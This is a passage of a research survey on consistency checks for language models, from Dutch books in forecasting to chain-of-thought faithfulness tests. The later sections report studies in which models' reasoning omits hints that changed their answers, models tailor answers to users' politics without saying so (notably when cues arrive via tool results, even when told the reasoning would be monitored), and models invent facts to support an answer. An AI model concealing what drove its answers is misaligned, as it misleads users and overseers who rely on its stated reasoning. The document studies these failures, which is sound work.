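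### Contradictions without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the rule behind such tests. If the questions x₁, x₂ and so on have a relation P that forces their true answers into a relation Q, then a model f is consistent only if

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

The true answers always satisfy Q, so answers that violate it can't all be true. These are common forms of the check.

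| Check | Questions | Answers that can't all be true |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Did the theatre open before 1915? Did it open in 1915 or later? | Yes to both, or no to both |
| Reversed comparison | Did the theatre open before the bridge? Did the bridge open before the theatre? | Yes to both |
| Transitive chain | Did the theatre open before the bridge, the bridge before the tunnel, and the tunnel before the theatre? | Yes to all three |
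| Consequence | How likely is Argentina to win the World Cup? How likely is it to survive the group stage? | A higher probability of winning |
| Partition | How likely is each of the only three candidates to win? | Probabilities that don't add up to 1 |

The questions need as much care as paraphrases. Answering no to both reversed comparisons is not a contradiction, because the theatre and the bridge may have opened on the same day. Answering no to both negation questions would be correct if the theatre never opened.

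### A pair of bets that always loses

Probabilities can contradict each other by degrees. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 that a city will approve a new bridge this year. In a separate conversation, it gives 0.45 that the city will not. The two add up to 1.15 instead of 1. If 0.70 is right, the second forecast should be 0.30, and if 0.45 is right, the first should be 0.55. Both are wrong if the true probability of approval, p, is 0.90. Whatever p is,

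$$|0.70 - p| + |0.45 - (1 - p)| \ge 0.15$$

so at least one forecast is off by 0.075 or more.

Someone who trusted both forecasts would consider 0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the city approves the bridge, and 0.45 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost 1.15, but only one of them can pay out, so a person who buys both loses 0.15 whatever the city decides.

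| Outcome | Cost of both tickets | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city approves the bridge | 1.15 | 1 | −0.15 |
| The city does not approve it | 1.15 | 1 | −0.15 |

If the forecasts added up to 0.90, the same person would lose 0.10 by selling both tickets instead.

A set of bets with a guaranteed loss for one side is a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, build on a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which proves that probabilities are coherent (they fit some probability distribution) exactly when no Dutch book exists. They measure incoherence by the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee:

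$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, and b_i is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. M_{ij} is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. In the bridge example, the best strategy is to stake half a unit against each event, which guarantees 0.075. This is half of 0.15 because the formula limits the total stake to one unit, while the two tickets have a stake of one unit each.

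### Chess positions, bail decisions and forecasts

Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to tasks where people can't easily tell whether a single answer is right. In one task, Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, rated chess positions. They generated 200,000 positions in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), Leela's ratings before and after the change differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. Severe contradictions were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

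In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it first denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

The third task was forecasting. The table shows how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% |
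| Quantities that can only rise or only fall over time, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The bridge forecasts are only 0.15 off, so they would pass the negation check. But the measure for Bayes' rule is a square root, so a gap of 0.04 between the two products is enough to reach the threshold. Comparing the two models on the same check is safer, and it shows that GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule.

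Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large paraphrase violations. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together, large negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but results for paraphrases and Bayes' rule did not improve.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

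Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models on ten kinds of check. They used questions from prediction websites and from news articles, all of which had known outcomes by the time of the study. To measure violations, they calculated the profit a trader could guarantee in a simulated market that started from the model's probabilities. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the profit is

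$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

The bridge forecasts give a value of 0.024. A check fails if the value reaches 0.01, which is about what forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 give. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.10 away from 1, but those forecasts give 0.057 because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1. By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed 58 percent of the negation checks on questions from prediction websites.

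Paleka and colleagues then compared violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation, prediction websites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
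| P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check was the best predictor of accuracy, while passing the negation check went with higher accuracy on one set and lower accuracy on the other. One reason may be that a model can pass simple checks without any information about the right answers. A model that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, but it fails the first check in the table because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

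The correlations also partly reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten checks.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in September 2026. They asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, for the probabilities of 14 linked events about a stock's next-day return, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The models' coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But a large gain in coherence can come with a small gain in accuracy, since the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training,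 which would distort their accuracy scores.

### Separate conversations

The result of a coherence check depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave three models 30 sets of linked forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a new conversation, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and check. When they asked the questions in one conversation, only 10 percent of the sets did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one set did for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect in GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events at once.

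This may also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models. Its checks compare the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes of the same event, and the model may well have given those probabilities together. Each question therefore needs a new conversation, as in a rephrasing test.

The inconsistencies found also depend on how an analyst reads the model's probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B about 480 statements and their negations. Judged by the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When it wrote the probabilities as numbers, it rejected both in 10 pairs but accepted both in 47.

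Li and colleagues also measured how large the violations would be from chance alone. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Variation between identical requests would produce a difference of only about 0.013.

### Putting events and places in order

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested reversed comparisons and transitive chains together. They asked 12 models to compare every pair of items in a set, for example by saying which came first, and drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be put in a line with every arrow pointing forward. A loop, such as theatre to bridge to tunnel and back to theatre, makes this impossible.

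With N items, the inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backwards, divided by the number of pairs:

$$I = \frac{\text{backward arrows}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

The loop of three has one backward arrow among three pairs, so its inconsistency score is 33 percent. Finding the order with the fewest backward arrows takes too long for large sets, so Lin and colleagues used an approximation that can overstate the inconsistency.

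The table shows results for three sets of 20 items to put in chronological order. The last column gives the error rate on a separate test with known answers, in which the models received ten family relationships among 11 people and had to work out the rest.

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | Family, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 9.8% |
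| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 8.8% |

No model was consistent on every task, and larger models were not always more consistent. Qwen3-235B gave contradictory answers more often than the much smaller Llama 3 8B on two of the three sets. In the family test, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as the great-grandfather of one relative and the grandmother of another.

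A low score doesn't show that the order is right. Many models made mistakes when comparing the longitudes of American cities, which are negative. A model that swapped east and west every time would score zero, because its answers would still be consistent with one another. Lin and colleagues give a more extreme example, an imaginary but coherent world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

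### When a model judges its own answers

Developers often have a model check its own work, such as code it has just written. This works only if the model applies the same standard when it writes and when it judges. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered it. In others, it wrote an example of a concept or a deliberately flawed explanation, then judged whether its own text fitted that description.

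The study covered 491 concepts and 3,951 test cases. Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the agreement rate C for the rate c expected by chance:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - c}{1 - c}$$

A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, so 80 percent agreement on a yes-or-no test becomes 0.6. Models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples, but 0.67 on examples meant to be invalid. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on the invalid ones, which is worse than chance.

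They then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on ordinary medical questions. They estimate that a consistency score 0.2 higher goes with about 25 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake. The dilemma in the title is that a developer would want a consistent model for automated review, but the more consistent models were more prone to these errors.

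The evidence for the dilemma is limited. The relationship held across models, but an individual model was not more error-prone on the concepts it applied most consistently. The evidence therefore rests largely on comparing ten models, which may differ in other ways. Much of the relationship also depended on one test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it reads would agree with itself on many of these tests and also approve its own mistakes.

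This can be reconciled with the forecasting studies, in which consistent models were more accurate. Those models received the questions separately, and it is hard to give compatible answers that way without a coherent view of the subject. Here, the model was shown its own text and could often be consistent simply by approving it.

### Finding the wrong answer

A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5 percent at 0.50. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Setting both probabilities to 0.45 removes the contradiction, but if the true values are 0.40 and 0.30, it also makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

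Paleka and colleagues had already tried to repair forecasts by replacing them with the nearest consistent ones, using their market measure to define distance. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or make them more consistent on other checks. Training for accuracy may work better, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced contradictions.

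In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise the probabilities in a group of linked forecasts by GPT-5.1, using the reasons GPT-5.1 gave for each forecast to decide which one to change. The table compares this method with other repairs on about 1,600 questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums that must equal 1 |
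|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent, so most of the gain depended on evidence that the probabilities alone don't contain. The untrained model eliminated every contradiction they measured, but its forecasts were less accurate than the contradictory ones it started with.

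## Comparing a model's stated reasons with what changes its answer

The reasons GPT-5.1 gave for its forecasts helped to repair them, but they may not have produced the forecasts, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

Suppose the bridge model answers 1932 and adds, "The passage gives this as the opening year." The passage does give that year, but the explanation is wrong if the model had memorised the date and would have answered 1932 anyway. Explanations written after the answer are called post-hoc. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it can also leave out other things that influenced the answer. Attribution scores and reworded questions are two ways to check whether a stated reason affected the answer.

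### Scoring the answer and the explanation separately

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, reason that an explanation should depend on the same parts of the prompt as the answer it explains. Their measure, CC-SHAP, estimates a Shapley value φ for every prompt token j and every output token t. It then puts the values on a common scale and averages them over the T tokens of the output:

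$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|} \qquad\qquad c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t$$

This gives one list of scores for the answer, a, and another for the explanation, e. CC-SHAP is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists have the same proportions, and 0 means they are unrelated. The following constructed example uses three sources instead of single tokens.

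| | Sentence with the date | Sentence about the architect | Question | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| First explanation | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Second explanation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, from GPT-2 to Falcon 40B, on 100 examples from each of five tasks. Agreement was low, and on three of the tasks no model scored above 0.25 for explanations written after the answer. Model size made no clear difference, but Llama 2 and Mistral models trained for chat usually scored higher than their base versions. For example, on a task about whether one sentence implies another, Mistral 7B scored −0.08 and its chat version scored 0.18.

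They also ran earlier tests on the same examples. Depending on the test, between 1 and 65 percent of Llama 2 7B's explanations on that task counted as faithful. GPT-2 scored 100 percent on a test that adds a suggested answer to the prompt and 0 percent on one that cuts the reasoning short. It hardly reacted to either edit, which is a pass on the first test and a failure on the second.

### Measuring the gap at scale and training to reduce it

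CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced Shapley values with cheaper scores from LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. This let them compare more than 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations, usually five per answer. They also compared rankings instead of score sizes, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

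where m is the number of prompt tokens and d_j is the difference between token j's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. "Worst" and "best" are averages over the lowest- and highest-scoring explanation of each answer.

| Questions | LIME: worst, mean, best | Integrated Gradients: worst, mean, best |
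|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense) | 0.05, 0.18, 0.32 | 0.34, 0.42, 0.49 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | −0.01, 0.12, 0.26 | 0.39, 0.46, 0.53 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | −0.02, 0.11, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.45, 0.52 |

Explanations of right and wrong answers scored about the same, so a high score is no sign that the answer is correct.

Admoni and colleagues then trained models to prefer the best explanation of each answer over the worst. On ECQA, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's mean LIME correlation from 0.182 to 0.206, while accuracy fell from 70.3 to 69.7 percent. Training only on the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.107. The gains carried over to other question sets. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another family, the correlation for the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

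Training a model to score well with LIME generally did not improve its scores with Integrated Gradients, and vice versa. Admoni and colleagues report that the two methods picked the same top explanation about 20 percent of the time and shared about 60 percent of their top three. They call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often. This makes it hard to tell whether training brought the explanations closer to the model's reasons or only closer to one method's scores. They point out that cosine similarity also improved, although they had not trained for it, but this is weak evidence because both measures use the same attribution scores.

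### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other, rather than faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and its explanations with different internal processes that happen to depend on the same words. It could also use the same process for both and still contradict itself.

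CC-SHAP also does not account for what the explanation claims. To write "I did not rely on the sentence that gives 1932", the model needs that sentence, so the explanation would depend heavily on it. If the answer also depended heavily on it, the denial would be false but would get a high CC-SHAP score. A truthful explanation can get a low score if it adds background from parts of the prompt that the answer didn't need. An analyst therefore has to read the explanation and compare its claims with the attribution scores.

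### Asking a question and its reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used contradictory answers to examine models' reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. The model's reasoning placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, and it answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In many of those runs, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Both arguments look reasonable when read separately, so the inconsistency is apparent only when they are compared.

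The full test has 4,834 pairs of questions about 29 properties, such as the latitude of places and the release dates of films. One question in each pair has the answer yes and the other no. Models answered each question ten times, with written reasoning. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
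- On all questions with the same property and comparison, the share of yes answers was at least 5 percentage points away from one half.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against this general tendency.

The last two conditions separate a systematic preference for yes or no from isolated mistakes.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
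| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
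| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did well, but more reasoning did not always help. With the larger reasoning limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer for lack of information less often and sometimes invented facts to support a yes or a no.

The lowest unfaithfulness rates are uncertain because some questions may still be ambiguous. A person who checked a sample judged about 2 percent of the pairs ambiguous, which is higher than the unfaithfulness rates of nine of the 16 models. The high rates are more certain. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared only places that differed in latitude or longitude but not both, GPT-4o-mini's rate was still 9.1 percent, while the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to zero.

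Even a clear contradiction has two possible explanations. The model may lean towards an answer and then produce reasons for it, or the wording may change which facts it recalls, in which case its reasoning could accurately report facts it recalled wrongly. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model changed its facts but not its argument in a median of 52 percent of pairs, for instance by giving a film two different release dates. Faulty recall could explain many of these. In a median of 18 percent, the model changed only its argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

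### Adding a hint and looking for an admission

Reversing a question reveals unplanned influences, while a hint test checks whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence that the researcher added to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests in 2023 and found that suggested answers swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned the suggestions. Anthropic extended the method in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it in 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 percent.

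Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated this design with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered without a hint, then with one that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. The hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, and the score is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

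Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly related to model size. Young also scored the answers with a second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models.

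| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

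The gap for the professor hint is large because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor as an acknowledgment, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The choice of procedure also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the second procedure, with 98.9 percent, and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts, with 68.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's test, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A single rate therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions.

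The models also tended to mention the hint in their reasoning but not in their final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about it. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because any added text can change an answer. If a model switches at random among the wrong options, it will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance, and then it has no influence from the hint to report. *CRoS* (October 2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answers correctly. Without options to choose from, the model is unlikely to reach the hinted wrong answer by chance. Adding a neutral sentence instead of a hint would show how many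 answers change anyway.

### Hints in emails and tool results

Agents often receive hints from documents they retrieve. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested in August how 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, handle such hints. They gave each model a question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and evidence of the user's politics. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. They then checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user.

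If F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states this decision, then the rate of unreported tailoring is

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

With F = 0.5 and V = 0.4, for example, 30 percent of all answers match the preference without an admission.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the user supplied it, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Hint tests that put the cue in the user's message may therefore make reasoning look more complete than it would be in an agent.

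The rate of unreported tailoring probably overestimates hidden influence, though. Between 43 and 58 percent of the answers matched the user's preference, but each topic had only two sides, so some would have matched anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence.

Both these large tests cover only open-weight models. Researchers can't check a closed model's reasoning unless the developer publishes that reasoning, which is why Arcuschin and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models.

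### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse false explanations with incomplete ones. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so leaving out the professor doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. They tested this by generating 128 responses to each hinted question and estimating the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of them mentioned the hint, the estimate is

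$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, it came close to 0.9 with 16 responses. For two small Llama models it stayed below 0.5, and for hints hidden in metadata or formatting it barely rose in any of the three.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models' reasoning was often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the estimate can only rise as k grows. A model that mentioned the hint in 13 percent of its responses would reach 0.89 with 16 responses, although a reader who saw only one would usually find no mention of the hint.

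Their second argument is stronger. They separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning by combining prompts and reasoning texts from different runs. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer after prompt x and reasoning c, and let the subscript h mark versions with the hint. Averaged over the questions, the effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad\qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

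In a constructed example, a professor favours option B, and the reasoning written after this hint never mentions the professor.

| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.60 |

The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50. Here the hint works mainly by changing the reasoning, which might focus on points in favour of B. In the real experiment, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect in all three small models on all three question sets, even when the reasoning didn't mention it. The direct effect was often about as large.

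This shows that the written reasoning can help produce the answer rather than just accompanying it. But it doesn't explain why the model preferred B, because the reasoning still leaves out the professor. Someone who wants to know why can use a hint test, although it is safer to conclude that "the reasoning did not report the hint" than that "the reasoning was unfaithful".

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) combines the two concerns by requiring reasoning to be sufficient for the answer, necessary for it, and complete, meaning that it includes all the parts of the prompt that mattered. In the example, the reasoning influences the answer but is incomplete.

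### Two procedures with the same answers

All these tests change a model's input and observe its output or the probability of that output. Even perfect tests of this kind would leave some questions about the model's reasoning unanswered.

Suppose a model receives two four-digit years and has to decide which is earlier. It could subtract the second from the first and check whether the result is negative, or compare the digits from left to right until two differ. Both methods are correct for every pair of different years, so the model's answers can't show which one it used. Deleting a year, rewording the question or reversing the order of the years doesn't help either if both methods give the same answer after the change.

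Attribution scores that depend only on the outputs, such as leave-one-out scores and Shapley values, don't help either. Neither does Integrated Gradients, because it is implementation invariant, which is usually an advantage but here means that both procedures get the same scores. If the model says it subtracted the years, the test results would be the same whether or not that is true.

Input tests can still rule out many accounts. Consider a third procedure, which compares only the last two digits.

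| Years | Subtraction | Digits from left to right | Last two digits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 and 1932 | 1912 is earlier | 1912 is earlier | 1912 is earlier |
| 1932 and 1912 | 1912 is earlier | 1912 is earlier | 1912 is earlier |
| 1899 and 1901 | 1899 is earlier | 1899 is earlier | 1901 is earlier |

A test limited to the twentieth century would never expose the third procedure, but one pair from different centuries does. Testing new kinds of input can rule out some explanations, but it can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same output for every input, so we could know every output and still not know which procedure the model uses. This limit is separate from the impossibility theorem, which concerns what can be inferred about a model's outputs from certain attribution scores.

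Written reasoning doesn't establish what a model's answer depends on, because the model can reach the same answer through different written reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small DeepSeek model was asked to name the city where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four responses gave New York, but each of those three chose a different company.

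A model's stated reasoning may also be valid without being how the model reached its answer. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had a separate system try to reproduce a model's answers from its reasoning steps, without seeing the problem. The system succeeded for 98 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers to school mathematics problems, but only 39 percent of its correct answers to HotpotQA questions, which depend on outside facts. A success shows that the steps are enough to reach the answer, but the model could have reached it by other means.

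Models can also do useful computation that they don't write down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes tests in which models received meaningless filler tokens in place of written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on another. The filler tokens gave the model more room to compute but did not show what it computed.

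### What internal evidence adds

An analyst with white-box access can look for traces of a procedure in the model's activations. A model that subtracts the years should represent their difference somewhere, while one that compares digits need not. If the analyst finds that difference and changes it from −20 to +20 without changing the prompt, a model that uses it should switch its answer. This test could distinguish two procedures even when no change to the prompt can.

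In a preliminary experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to a model's activations, to predict how often Llama 3.3 70B would answer yes to a given type of question. The probes used activations from the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. On question types left out of training, the best probe explained 67 percent of the variation. This supports the view that the model often leans towards an answer before it starts writing its reasoning.

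The figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and position. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations. To show that the model uses it, researchers would have to change those activations and see whether the answers change, which Arcuschin and colleagues suggest as a next step.

Zaman and Srivastava looked for the professor hint with the logit lens, a method that converts activations from the middle of a network into the tokens the model would be most likely to output if processing stopped there. Words related to the hint ranked among the top five at some points where the written reasoning did not mention it, such as near "however" or at the start of a numbered step. The researchers call this view coarse because it doesn't show whether the hint affected the answer at those points, so they also swapped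 the reasoning texts.

Internal evidence is also incomplete. A probe finds only what the analyst trained it to look for. A model may store the same information in several places, so changing one copy may have no effect. A large change can also push the activations into a state that no real prompt would produce, much as deleting part of a prompt can leave text unlike anything the model normally reads. Even with a full account of the computation, someone would still have to judge whether the explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that nobody has settled how much the processes behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.
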